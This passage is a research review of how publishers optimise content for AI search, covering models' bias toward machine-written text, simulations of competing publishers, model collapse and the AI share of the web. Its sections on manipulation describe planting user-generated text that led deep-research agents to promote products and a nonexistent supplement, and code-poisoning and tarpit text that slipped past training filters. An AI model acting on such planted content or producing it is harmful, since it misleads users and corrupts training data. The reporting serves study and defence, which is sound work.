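| Puerto and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | An earlier citation | No | 0.36 places with the best edit |
| Wu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | A larger share of the answer | No | 20.2 to 43.8 with AutoGEO |
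| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5 mini | Any citation | Yes | 50% to 39% with AutoGEO's body text |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-6 | First of six pages | No | 76% of brands with CORE |

Differences in design explain much of the conflict, but not all of it, since Claude and ChatGPT disagreed about the same text. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reviewed 45 studies up to July 2026 and found none that showed a stable effect, across platforms and over time, on either of the outcomes publishers most want to know about: whether AI systems find a page and what users do afterwards.

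### Whether models favour text written by models

An LLM rewrote the content in nearly all of these experiments. If models favour a text because an LLM wrote it, organizations have a reason to use AI for their writing even when the AI adds nothing to the content.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, took descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site. GPT-4 reduced each to a list of features, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a new description from that list. The researchers then gave a model the human and machine descriptions of the same product, without telling it that the product was the same, and asked it to recommend one. GPT-4 chose the option with the GPT-4 description 88 percent of the time. Research assistants who did not know the source of each description preferred the GPT-4 one only 28 percent of the time.

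The human comparison matters because a machine's description might simply be better. That may explain the results of a similar test with abstracts of scientific papers, in which the larger models chose GPT-4's abstracts about 70 to 80 percent of the time and people chose them 60 percent of the time. The human comparison was small, and the judges were research assistants rather than shoppers. *AI–AI bias* (2025), the published version of the study, again found that models favoured items with LLM descriptions more often than people did.

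Many models also tend to pick whichever text comes first, which can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine's text in 90 percent of the remaining cases. If each text comes first equally often, the model will choose the machine's text 58 percent of the time, so it would seem to have almost no preference.

I know of no full replication with current models among these studies, but Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the published version. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. Models were an estimated 2 percentage points more likely to choose their own text than another model's. That difference could easily be chance, and the data make a difference of more than about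 4 points very unlikely. LLM judges that favour their own answers are a separate problem. Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and has a commercial interest in whether one text can suit them all.

A shop that sells to both people and AI assistants might therefore face a conflict. Suppose assistants choose a machine-written description over a human-written one 86 percent of the time, and people do so 36 percent of the time. The machine-written description would win more sales overall once assistants made more than about 28 percent of the choices. The real threshold could be quite different, because shoppers rarely choose between two descriptions of the same thing. Laurito and colleagues warn that paying for a good LLM could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market. GPT-4's descriptions did much better than GPT-3.5's when models did the choosing, which suggests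 that sellers who can afford better LLMs might benefit more.

All five models in the reanalysis date from 2024 or earlier. Claude's preference for the plain product pages shows that a newer model does not necessarily favor AI-rewritten text. But the plain text came from a template, so this result is not direct evidence about human writing.

The evidence on retrieval is weaker. Source bias is a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text with much the same content. Żatuchin cites one study in which models favoured their own passages when the task depended on style but not when it depended on facts, and another in which the outcome depended on whether a passage kept the answer. Kim and colleagues' results don't suggest a strong bias either. LLM rewriting slightly lowered pages' average rank, even with the retriever that compares meanings, but they chose pages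 that had already succeeded, which made a fall more likely.

### Exposure to manipulation

Some people try to influence AI answers by deception. In Wu and colleagues' tests on Gemini, two manipulative methods raised a page's share of the answer from 20 to about 31 percent and made the answers slightly less clear. AutoGEO raised the share to 44 percent, so a publisher may have little to gain from deception on its own pages. Deception may be more tempting to someone promoting a worthless product, who has no good page to improve.

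In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied AI systems that run many searches and write a long report. Pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads, made up 17 to 23 percent of what three open research systems retrieved and 12 percent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research.

Zhang and colleagues simulated planted text without changing real web pages. When a search returned one altered page, 38 to 51 percent of the open systems' reports mentioned the product that page promoted. In a test with questions about medical supplements, the systems recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of reports. The researchers could not run the full test on OpenAI's or Google's products without planting false text where real users might read it, so these rates may not apply to those products.

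After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities reported that they had been targets of such text and changed how they moderate posts, so volunteers now do part of the work of protecting AI answers. Among the AI systems' own defences, simple filters did not reliably catch the planted text, and excluding every page that the public can edit stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

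## Simulations of many publishers adapting at once

Most experiments on rewriting change one page once and leave its competitors unchanged, but on the live web competitors can respond. Puerto and colleagues found that an edit helps a page less as more of its competitors make the same edit. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes measuring this by testing each edit when 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of competitors have adopted it. That test would still cover only one round of changes. If short paragraphs help a page rank and every site adopts them, they no longer distinguish the top-ranked pages, and publishers who study the next top-ranked pages will copy something else.

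Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) point out in *Competitive Search* that researchers usually test ranking software on a fixed collection of documents, which cannot show how authors will respond to the ranking. They imagine a page that covers a common topic, A, and a topic that no other page covers, B. Its publisher deletes the part about B to make the page more focused and rank higher for A. People who search for B then find nothing, so the web has lost information even if every ranking was correct. A local news site might cause such a loss by cutting the councillors' votes from its article about the garden waste charge.

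Researchers use contests and simulations to study what happens when many publishers adapt at once. This is very hard to study on the live web, where pages change for many reasons and search companies keep their records private.

### Twenty rounds of CHASE

CHASE, a simulation that Gao and colleagues released in August 2026, starts with documents from C-SEO Bench, the test collection of Puerto and colleagues. It covers six domains, with 20 questions in each and five to ten documents competing on every question. Each round has up to four steps:

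1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each question. It does this five times with the documents in a different order, and the simulation averages the ranks.
2. A simple classifier compares the top 10 percent of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, number of paragraphs and density of statistics. The simulation picks the five features that most strongly mark the winners and calculates the winners' average for each.
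3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29 percent of the losing documents, chosen at random, to bring them closer to those averages. Its instructions are to keep every factual claim and invent nothing. The winners stay as they are.
4. At the start and after every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Documents that ranked higher were also more likely to be cited. When Gemini wrote answers from the same documents, a document it cited had outranked one it didn't cite about 85 percent of the time.

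The simulation makes losing documents more like the winners, but documents that resemble the winners may not be better. Gao and colleagues test this with a rank correlation between closeness to the winning profile and quality. The correlation is 1 if both put the documents in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The last column of the table shows how similar in meaning the documents for the same question were, on a scale where identical documents score 1.

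| Domain | Correlation with quality, start to round 20 | Average quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 to 0.063 | 3.51 to 3.62 | 0.731 to 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 to 0.062 | 2.27 to 2.23 | 0.334 to 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 to 0.004 | 3.02 to 2.84 | 0.406 to 0.419 |
| Web pages | 0.202 to 0.095 | 2.91 to 2.83 | 0.513 to 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 to 0.060 | 2.20 to 2.19 | 0.517 to 0.524 |
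| Debates | 0.104 to 0.039 | 3.03 to 3.03 | 0.626 to 0.628 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.018 to 0.107, with an average of 0.068. If a rise and a fall were equally likely in each domain, all six would fall only one time in 64.

However, the correlations were weak from the start. At the highest, 0.202, closeness to the winning profile accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in quality ranks. A publisher who copied the winners' features therefore had little reason to expect a better page in round 1, and slightly less reason by round 20.

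The result also depends on when the simulation stopped. In news, the correlation was 0.191 in round 15, above its starting value, but dropped to 0.060 in round 20. In retail, it had fallen nearly to zero by round 5 and then partly recovered.

Average quality barely changed for news and debates. It fell most for books, by 0.18 points, although their correlation fell least because it was already low. Quality rose by 0.11 points for retail descriptions, even though their correlation dropped. A falling correlation therefore means that a high-ranking style is becoming a poorer guide to which pages are good, not that the pages are getting worse. This is a mild case of Goodhart's law.

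To test whether any repeated rewriting would lower the correlation, Gao and colleagues reran three domains with random targets in place of the winners' features. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debates and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. This suggests that rewriting toward the winners' features matters, but the comparison is unreliable. The two versions should have started with about equal correlations, because GPT had not yet rewritten anything. In debates, however, the main runs started at 0.104 and the control at 0.009, a gap larger than the 0.065 fall in the main runs. Another set of debate runs, which gave every loser a 30 percent chance of being rewritten, started at 0.050.

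The "CH" in CHASE stands for "content homogenization", but the simulation produced very little of it. Similarity changed by at most 0.014, and retail documents became slightly less alike. The design may have hidden some convergence. Because GPT had to keep every factual claim, no simulated publisher could delete topic B. And the similarity score compares what documents are about, so it could miss five sites adopting the same headings and bullet points.

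Another Claude model compared 3,472 rewrites with the versions immediately before them and found that 3.4 percent introduced invented material. A document that never wins goes through nearly six rewrites in 20 rounds. If these errors occur independently, almost one in five such documents would gain at least one.

### Contests between human writers

Real publishers, unlike the losers in CHASE, have to work out for themselves which features to copy. A group at the Technion, a university in Israel, has studied how people do this. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) had 52 students compete on 31 search queries over eight rounds, usually with five students per query. The students wrote texts of up to 150 words, saw how the previous round's texts had ranked, and revised their own. They did not know the ranking rule, but ranking well improved their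 course grades. Exact copies of another text were ranked at the bottom.

Students who kept losing and eventually won had gradually made their texts more like those of earlier winners. They added query words if the winners used more of them and removed some if the winners used fewer. This pattern leaves out students who imitated the winner and kept losing. But in rounds where the winner changed, software with no information about the ranking rule correctly labeled 88 percent of texts as winners or losers, based on how the texts had changed and how similar they were to the previous winner, compared with 75 percent for labeling every text a loser.

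Raifer and colleagues also proved that imitation can be a sensible response to a hidden rule. Suppose a ranker prefers one particular length, which nobody knows, and a 60-word text loses to a 100-word one. The ideal length must be more than 60 words, or the shorter text would have been closer to it and won. Its publisher can therefore lengthen it with some confidence, but would gain nothing by shortening it. The proof assumes that the ranker has a single ideal value for each feature. The ranker in the contest was more complicated, but the students behaved as if it worked this way.

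When every losing publisher imitates the winner, the publishers form a herd. Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2021), in *Driving the Herd*, studied how a search engine could use this tendency to steer what publishers write towards a chosen goal. A search engine could also steer them by accident. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that if a page with false claims ranks first, other publishers may copy the claims along with the style.

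### Contests between language models

Researchers have to run a new student contest whenever they want to try a new ranker. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with LLMs, on a platform they later renamed LEMSS. Four or five copies of one small model competed on each of 30 queries for 30 rounds. Each copy had a different persona, such as a student or an English teacher.

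The models imitated winners too, and the top two texts became more alike as the rounds went on. Mordo and colleagues conclude that LLMs reduce variety more than people do, but their count of distinct texts only weakly supports this. An earlier student contest averaged 3.8 distinct texts out of four per query, while two contests between copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 3.75 and 3.6. The students also played only seven rounds. The loss of variety was clearer with Google's Gemma 2, whose games with five writers ended with about 2.5 distinct texts.

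Mordo and colleagues tried one ranker that matches words and two that compare meanings, and the texts converged in much the same way under all three. Changing the LLM that wrote the texts, or its prompt, affected convergence more. If this holds on the web, texts from publishers who all use the same popular LLM could grow alike however Google changes its ranking. But every contest used copies of a single model, which probably exaggerates the convergence. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that researchers have also seen imitation in contests that mix people and LLMs.

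These contests tended to settle, with edits becoming smaller over time. Human raters scored the Llama texts higher for quality than the students' texts, though scores for LLM texts fell slightly over the 30 rounds. Telling Llama not to copy its rivals kept more texts distinct but seemed to lower their quality and relevance. Mordo and colleagues suggest that copying may spread the good qualities of a winning page, since winners are generally more relevant. A ban on copying could then protect variety but serve readers somewhat less well.

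### When publishers stop adjusting

Whether publishers settle down depends partly on how a ranking shares out visitors. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, model pages as points in a space. Every publisher has an original page that it would prefer to keep, and it receives

payoff = chance of ranking first − λ × distance from its original page

where λ sets how much the publisher dislikes changing its page.

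Suppose two sites prefer to write long background reports, at 0 on a scale, while searchers want a short practical answer, at 1. Ranking first adds 1 to a site's payoff, and moving its page to x subtracts 0.8x². If the page closer to 1 always ranks first, each site can win by moving just past the other, and the winner's payoff is at least 0.2 anywhere on the scale. The sites keep passing each other until one reaches 1. The other could only tie there, for a payoff of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it goes back to 0. The winner now needs to be only slightly above 0 to stay first, so it moves back too, and the cycle repeats.

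Madmon and colleagues simulated two publishers competing under a rule that always puts the most relevant page first. Most of these simulations never settled. Searchers would get an almost perfect page for a while and then lose it. The rule gives searchers the best result at any one moment, but it did not give them the best results over time.

One alternative is to make a site's chance of ranking first rise in a straight line with how much more relevant its page is than its rivals' pages. Madmon and colleagues prove that publishers always settle under such a rule. With the steepest slope the rule allows, both sites in the example would stop at about 0.38 and each would rank first half the time. But the slope must be flatter when more publishers compete, so in a crowded market the rule barely rewards relevance.

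They also tried softmax, a formula that gives more relevant pages a higher chance of ranking first without ruling out the others. Competition between publishers settled in all of their main simulations with this formula, although they constructed a case in which it could cycle. When they set softmax to favour relevant pages strongly, searchers did better in the long run than under the winner-takes-all rule, but publishers did worse because their pages moved further from what they wanted to write.

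AI assistants may already divide attention in roughly this way, since they give different answers to the same question. A site cited in 30 percent of an assistant's answers still has something to lose from a drastic rewrite, even if a rival appears in 60 percent. Whether this makes publishers' behavior more stable in practice is unknown.

These results mostly concern two publishers who know the ranking rule and compete on one query. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) shows that when publishers compete on several queries at once, as most websites do, there may be no stable outcome.

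Search companies could fight herding by deliberately showing a mix of pages. Mordo, Reinman and colleagues (2025) found in *Ameliorating the Herding Effect Driven by Search Engines using Diversity-Based Ranking* that this can help. However, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* that two common ways of diversifying results can leave publishers without a stable outcome, so that they keep changing their pages. The researchers also showed how to design diversified rankings that do have a stable outcome, but found a general trade-off between varied results and a stable set of pages.

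### What the simulations leave out

The ranker stays fixed in these simulations. A real search company might notice that a feature has stopped indicating quality and give it less weight, in which case CHASE overstates the drift. Retraining could also make things worse, since in the theory of performative prediction it can reinforce a ranker's earlier preferences or fail to converge.

CHASE gives losing sites a much clearer signal than any real publisher gets, because the simulation calculates the winners' features from full rankings. A site with a noisy tracker would often target the wrong feature, so its rewriting would be more like the random-target runs, where the correlation fell less or not at all. But a site that can't tell which features matter may copy the whole winning page, so noise could reduce variety more than CHASE suggests.

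The simulated publishers are also less capable than real ones could be. Those in CHASE respond to the latest ranking without planning ahead or considering their rivals. *RLRF* (2025) trained LLM writers on a ranker's feedback, and the trained writers outperformed those that had only examples in their prompts. Publishers using similarly trained writers could adapt faster than the ones in CHASE.

CHASE puts no penalty on rewriting, although only some losers rewrite in each round. A realistic penalty would slow the process. The straight-line rule of Madmon and colleagues shows how much it might matter. Two sites whose original pages differ keep about 62 percent of the difference once they settle if λ, the weight of the penalty, is 0.8, but only 17 percent if λ is 0.1. LLMs have greatly reduced the labour of rewriting, which pushes towards the second figure. They have done less to change the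 other part of the penalty, a publisher's reluctance to run something it didn't want to write.

In these models, readers never give up on a bad page. On the real web, people who feel misled may not come back, so publishers have an incentive to protect quality, but CHASE leaves this incentive out. The incentive is weaker when people read an assistant's answer and never see the page it draws on.

The same simulated publishers also return every round, however few visitors they get, and rework existing texts. If some closed instead, the loss of variety could easily be larger than any that CHASE recorded.

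## Effects on the data used to train models

The rewritten texts in CHASE stayed within the simulation, but on the real web a developer may crawl a rewritten page and train its next model on it. Organizations can change training data by tailoring text to AI systems, publishing AI-written text, withdrawing text from crawlers, or planting text for models to learn. Researchers have shown that AI now writes a substantial part of the web and that many sites restrict AI crawlers. The evidence on whether these changes have made models worse comes mostly from small laboratory models.

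### From a published page to a trained model

Suppose the local news site has an LLM rewrite its article on the garden waste charge, and the LLM invents the statistic that 87 percent of residents support the charge. An editor who checks the text can catch the error. If nobody catches it, other sites may repeat the number, and a later correction won't reach every copy.

Next, a crawler has to collect the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month and gives the copies away. Its crawls since 2019 have captured an average of 2.74 billion pages each, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The crawler does not check whether a page is accurate, and a paywall, a login or a line in robots.txt can keep it out. The archive may therefore include the free article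 with the invented number and miss a careful one that a newspaper sells to subscribers.

The developer then filters the archive, typically by extracting the main text from each page, identifying its language, applying simple rules about what proper prose looks like and removing near-duplicates. Some pipelines also use a classifier to score quality. These steps remove menus, a lot of spam and most word-for-word copies, but they can't detect that the 87 percent figure is false.

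Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, showed that a small change to text can be enough to satisfy such rules. They tested the output of crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4 percent of this text survived filtering. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the share to 91.9 percent, because the filter used punctuation as a proxy for real prose.

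A single page has very little influence in training because the model learns from a vast number of others. The model is more likely to learn the 87 percent figure if thirty sites repeat it in their own words, which near-duplicate removal would not catch. Developers can reduce the risk by giving trusted sources more weight. They also train the model further on their own examples and feedback. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) expect AI-written web pages to leave this later stage largely unaffected.

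### Text written to please AI systems

None of these studies measured how much training data consists of pages that someone rewrote to suit AI systems. That would be hard to measure, because a page rewritten for ChatGPT can look just like one that a good editor revised.

The closest experiment is Meta's *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), which used an LLM to rephrase crawled web pages either as clear prose like Wikipedia's or as a series of questions and answers. Common GEO advice recommends similar styles. The study trained models with up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and measured how well they predicted other text. Models trained only on rephrased pages did about as well as those trained on the original pages. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached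 the same accuracy five to ten times faster than original text alone.

Tidy structure therefore doesn't seem to harm training and may help it. But the original pages came from an unfiltered crawl, so the rephrasing may have done some of the cleaning that developers normally do with filters. Besides rephrasing text, GEO can add invented statistics, as Kong and colleagues found. A model that learned a false figure for a flask's heat retention would predict other text about as well as before, so Meta's test would barely detect the error.

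Publishers could also write for the filters that select training data. FineWeb-Edu, a public training set, uses a classifier to pick out pages that look educational, and anyone can run that classifier on a draft, as companies can with BERT. Publishers have little reason to do this for now, because getting into a training set brings a news site no visitors. A company that wants models to know its brand has more to gain.

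### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates of the share of web pages with AI-written text range from a tenth to a third:

| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English | July 2026 | 10% |
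| Bestvater and colleagues | English, with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published | First half of 2025 | 35% |

All of them count text that AI edited substantially as well as text it wrote from scratch. The two English figures for the summer of 2026, 33 and 10 percent, are hard to reconcile because both come from Common Crawl and rely mainly on the same detector, Open Pangram. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected for its mistakes. The basic correction is

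true share = (flagged share − e) ÷ (s − e)

where e is the share of human pages that the detector flags by mistake and s is the share of AI pages that it catches. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably human. In the benchmark tests that Visokay and colleagues considered fair, it caught 72.5 percent of English text written entirely by AI. With those two rates, Pew's 10 percent becomes (10 − 1) ÷ (72.5 − 1), or 12.6 percent, which is still far from 33.

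Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the researchers set the detector and chose pages. Visokay and colleagues used a more sensitive setting that flagged 4.5 percent of English pages from before 2022. At Pew's stricter setting, the detector may catch much less than 72.5 percent. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, such as login screens, which lower the AI share when counted. Pew's 10 percent probably underestimates AI use on pages with real text.

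The 24 percent estimate for all languages has weaknesses too. On non-English text, Open Pangram caught only 36.3 percent of AI writing in a test with models from around 2023, and the correction depends heavily on that number. Suppose the detector flags 8 percent of pages in some language, 2 percent by mistake. If it catches 36.3 percent of AI pages, the true share is 17 percent, but if it catches 70.8 percent, as a newer commercial detector did in the same test, the true share is 9 percent. Open Pangram also flagged 28.5 percent of the older pages that mixed English with another language, and such pages are a quarter of the web that Visokay and colleagues measured. Even after correction, their model put the AI share at about 2 percent in December 2021, when it should have been close to zero. The stated margin of error, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, therefore looks too narrow.

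Dolezal and colleagues used the commercial detector Pangram v3 on pages from the Internet Archive. In their own tests it made no mistakes on texts of more than 50 words, but they tested only 20 human and 20 AI texts of each length. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in ten would still classify all 20 human texts correctly 12 percent of the time.

The Pew Research Center treats the matching figure from Dolezal and colleagues as support for its own figure of 35 percent. The match may be partly luck, since Pew's figure includes pages published as early as 2023, when AI text was rarer, and only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. Pew also found that Open Pangram and a commercial detector agreed on 96 percent of pages. That agreement means less than it seems to, because two detectors that each flagged a random 5 percent of pages would agree on over 90 percent.

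Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The marketing firm Graphite found that the AI share of new English articles had been roughly stable since early 2025. Both findings could be right, because the AI share of all pages can rise while the share of new pages stays the same. If a fifth of all pages are new each year, and AI wrote 45 percent of the new pages but only 5 percent of those they replace, the AI share of all pages rises by 8 points a year.

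AI text is rarer on the sites that developers are likely to trust most. It appears on 11.6 percent of pages from the most heavily linked sites, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5 percent of pages from the least linked, such as hair salons and roofing contractors. The share is about 6 percent on .gov and .edu sites. A training set weighted toward well-linked sites would contain less AI text than the web as a whole. Local news may be an exception. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which detected AI use in about 9 percent, mostly at small local outlets.

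Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than human pages and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. In months with more AI text, the pages as a whole were also more alike and more positive. The monthly pattern is based on only 33 months of data, and any two things that both rose over that period would appear related. The researchers found no significant increase in false claims or in uniformity of style, although most Americans they surveyed believed both had increased. Some models favor machine-written product descriptions, which gives sellers another reason to publish more AI text.

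### What happens when models learn from models

A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the danger of training models on AI-generated text, which they called model collapse. In an early version of the work, they trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. The models' errors on real text rose, then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Later models also began to generate sentences that the first would never have produced.

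A much simpler model shows why variety disappears. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely the numbers spread.) Fit a new bell curve to them, using their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, throw the old ones away and repeat. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow:

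expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

The expected variance shrinks by 1 percent a generation, to 90 percent of the original after 10 generations, 61 percent after 50 and 37 percent after 100. Rare values decline fastest. At the start, about one number in 370 lies more than 3 from the centre. Once the variance has fallen to 0.37, fewer than one in a million do, if the centre hasn't moved.

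Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, as Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) did in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, keeps the expected variance at 1. The variance in every run still eventually shrinks towards zero. After 100 generations, a typical run has about 36 percent of its starting variance, while a few runs with a very large variance keep the average up.

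Larger samples slow the process greatly. With a million numbers per generation in place of 100, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01 percent in 100 generations. Suresh and colleagues proved a similar result for words. If a word occurs λ times in the original text, its chance of surviving k rounds is at least

1 − e^(−λ/k)

After ten rounds, a word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to survive. A word that occurred ten times has at least a 63 percent chance, and a word that occurred once has at least about a 10 percent chance. If something similar holds for facts, information about how the local councillors voted would disappear from a model long before the capital of France did.

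In all these cases, each generation's output replaces the data before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous data, errors rose with every generation. When the researchers added the stories to the earlier data instead, errors stayed level or fell. When they replaced the data but made each new set larger, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

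They explain the difference with a simple linear model in which researchers can calculate the error exactly. If the first model's error is 1, the later errors are roughly as follows:

| Treatment of old data | What generation i adds to the error | Error after 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Replace it with ever larger sets | 1/i | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep it and add to it | 1/i² | 1.55 | 1.63 |

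In the last row the error never passes π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which contradict one another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided if errors stay within a limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. In the linear example, ten batches of human data would give an error of about 0.1, so an error of 1.55 after ten generations would count as collapse under this test. By this standard, AI text does little damage to what a model already learned from people but is a very poor substitute for more human writing.

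Schaeffer and colleagues argue that replacement is unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. I find this convincing, though they are partly defending their own work, since Schaeffer also helped write the study of accumulating data. They expect models to lose some rare material, though they don't know how much, but they don't expect a catastrophic collapse. They also describe an intermediate case that may be the most realistic, in which all the data accumulate but each developer can train on only a sample of them. Errors appeared to level off in experiments on this case, but no one had proved that they must.

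Later papers attach more conditions to this reassurance. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a model can stay accurate as data accumulate, even if the share of human data shrinks towards zero. Without the proof's assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, although the examples that show this are artificial. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that keeping a high enough share of real data is critical. The share matters less in some of these theories than in others, and none of them includes an estimate of the share a large commercial model needs.

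In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, a model that generated faces got slowly worse even with accumulating data. It kept broad differences such as gender but stopped producing details such as glasses.

Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models in one of the largest studies of AI-written training data, but each model learned from AI text for only one generation. They tested web pages rephrased by an LLM and new "textbooks" that an LLM wrote from outlines. Models trained on textbooks alone did notably worse than those trained on web pages. With enough data, a mixture with one-third textbooks did better than web pages alone, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks did not. Only the textbooks hurt performance, possibly because an LLM keeps most of a person's content when it rephrases a page but has to supply the content itself when it writes a textbook. Studies of how much of the web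 is AI text generally don't separate rephrased text from newly written text.

None of this evidence shows that models in service have become worse. Commercial models improved greatly while the AI-generated share of the web rose from near zero to about a quarter, so a general collapse is very unlikely to have happened so far. The improvement doesn't prove that the AI text was harmless, because developers also used more computing power and better methods. The models may have improved less than they would have with a cleaner web, or lost rare facts that few benchmarks cover. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train identical models on equal amounts of text from the crawls of 2021 and 2026 and then test both on obscure subjects that had not changed in between.

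### Material that leaves the training supply

The share of human writing in training data also falls when people withdraw it or stop producing it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite research finding that over 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used collection of web text, became fully closed to crawlers between 2023 and 2024. Zhao and Berman cite research finding that about 48 percent of widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers.

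These figures count sites that have asked crawlers to stay away, but their text may still reach a model. Some crawlers ignore robots.txt, and Zhao and Berman cite experiments in which compliance fell as the instructions became stricter. Other sites may carry copies of the text. Developers also keep their earlier crawls, so a block in 2024 doesn't remove an article collected in 2022. They mainly lose new reporting. A few publishers reversed their blocks in 2024, possibly because they feared losing visitors.

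When sites block crawlers, the mix of pages left for training also changes. If AI wrote 24 of every 100 pages and a fifth of the human-written pages then closed to crawlers, about 85 pages would remain, and the AI share would rise to 28 percent without anyone publishing anything new. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so some of the rise in AI share that Visokay and colleagues measured may come from human-written pages leaving the archive. News sites have blocked AI crawlers much more often than shops have, so the remaining pages include proportionally less journalism and more product descriptions.

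Some major publishers now restrict the Internet Archive's crawlers as well, often because they fear that AI developers will train on the archived copies, according to *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026). Journalists use the archive to recover deleted pages and check earlier versions of sites. Researchers, including Dolezal and colleagues and Zhao and Berman, also rely on it, so the restrictions may make it harder to measure how the web is changing.

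Other material never gets written. Programmers used to post questions on the website Stack Overflow, where volunteers answered them in public, and developers trained models on the answers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs reported in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to mathematics forums and to similar Russian and Chinese sites, where fewer people could use ChatGPT. The comparison is good evidence that ChatGPT caused some of the fall, but AI does not explain the whole decline. Stack Overflow had been losing questions for years, and many users complained about its strict moderators. The drop also matters less if the missing questions repeated old ones.

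The evidence for Wikipedia is weaker. Lyu and colleagues (2025), whom Zhao and Berman cite, found that editing fell more on popular new articles that overlapped with what ChatGPT could write than on other articles. This suggests that people contribute less where an assistant already has an answer, but doesn't establish how much Wikipedia has lost overall.

Sadeddine and colleagues warn that publishers might stop writing and leave models short of training data. They base this warning on incentives, and no one has measured such an effect. Zhao and Berman found no fall in the hiring of journalists at large publishers. Losing a small local paper would probably affect a model more than a slight cut at a national one, because the local paper may be the only source for what it covers.

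### Text planted for models to learn

Some people publish text hoping that models will learn from it, either to spread a claim or to sabotage training. Both practices are hard to detect from the outside.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied Poison Fountain, a service that tries to sabotage AI training by sending crawlers computer code that looks normal but often contains mistakes. The researchers found invented facts, faulty logic or misused software functions in 66.5 percent of its code samples. A public filtering pipeline still let through 93.6 percent of them, almost the same as the 95.0 percent for real code. The filter checks whether a file looks like code but doesn't run it.

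Very little of this material seems to have reached training data so far. The researchers found 564 different documents from such tools in Common Crawl, which holds billions of pages, and a single tarpit page in the training set FineWeb. They could look for output from only three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, so the true number is probably higher. Most opponents of AI also prefer other methods. Poisoning made up 4.6 percent of the actions that people discussed in the communities the researchers studied.

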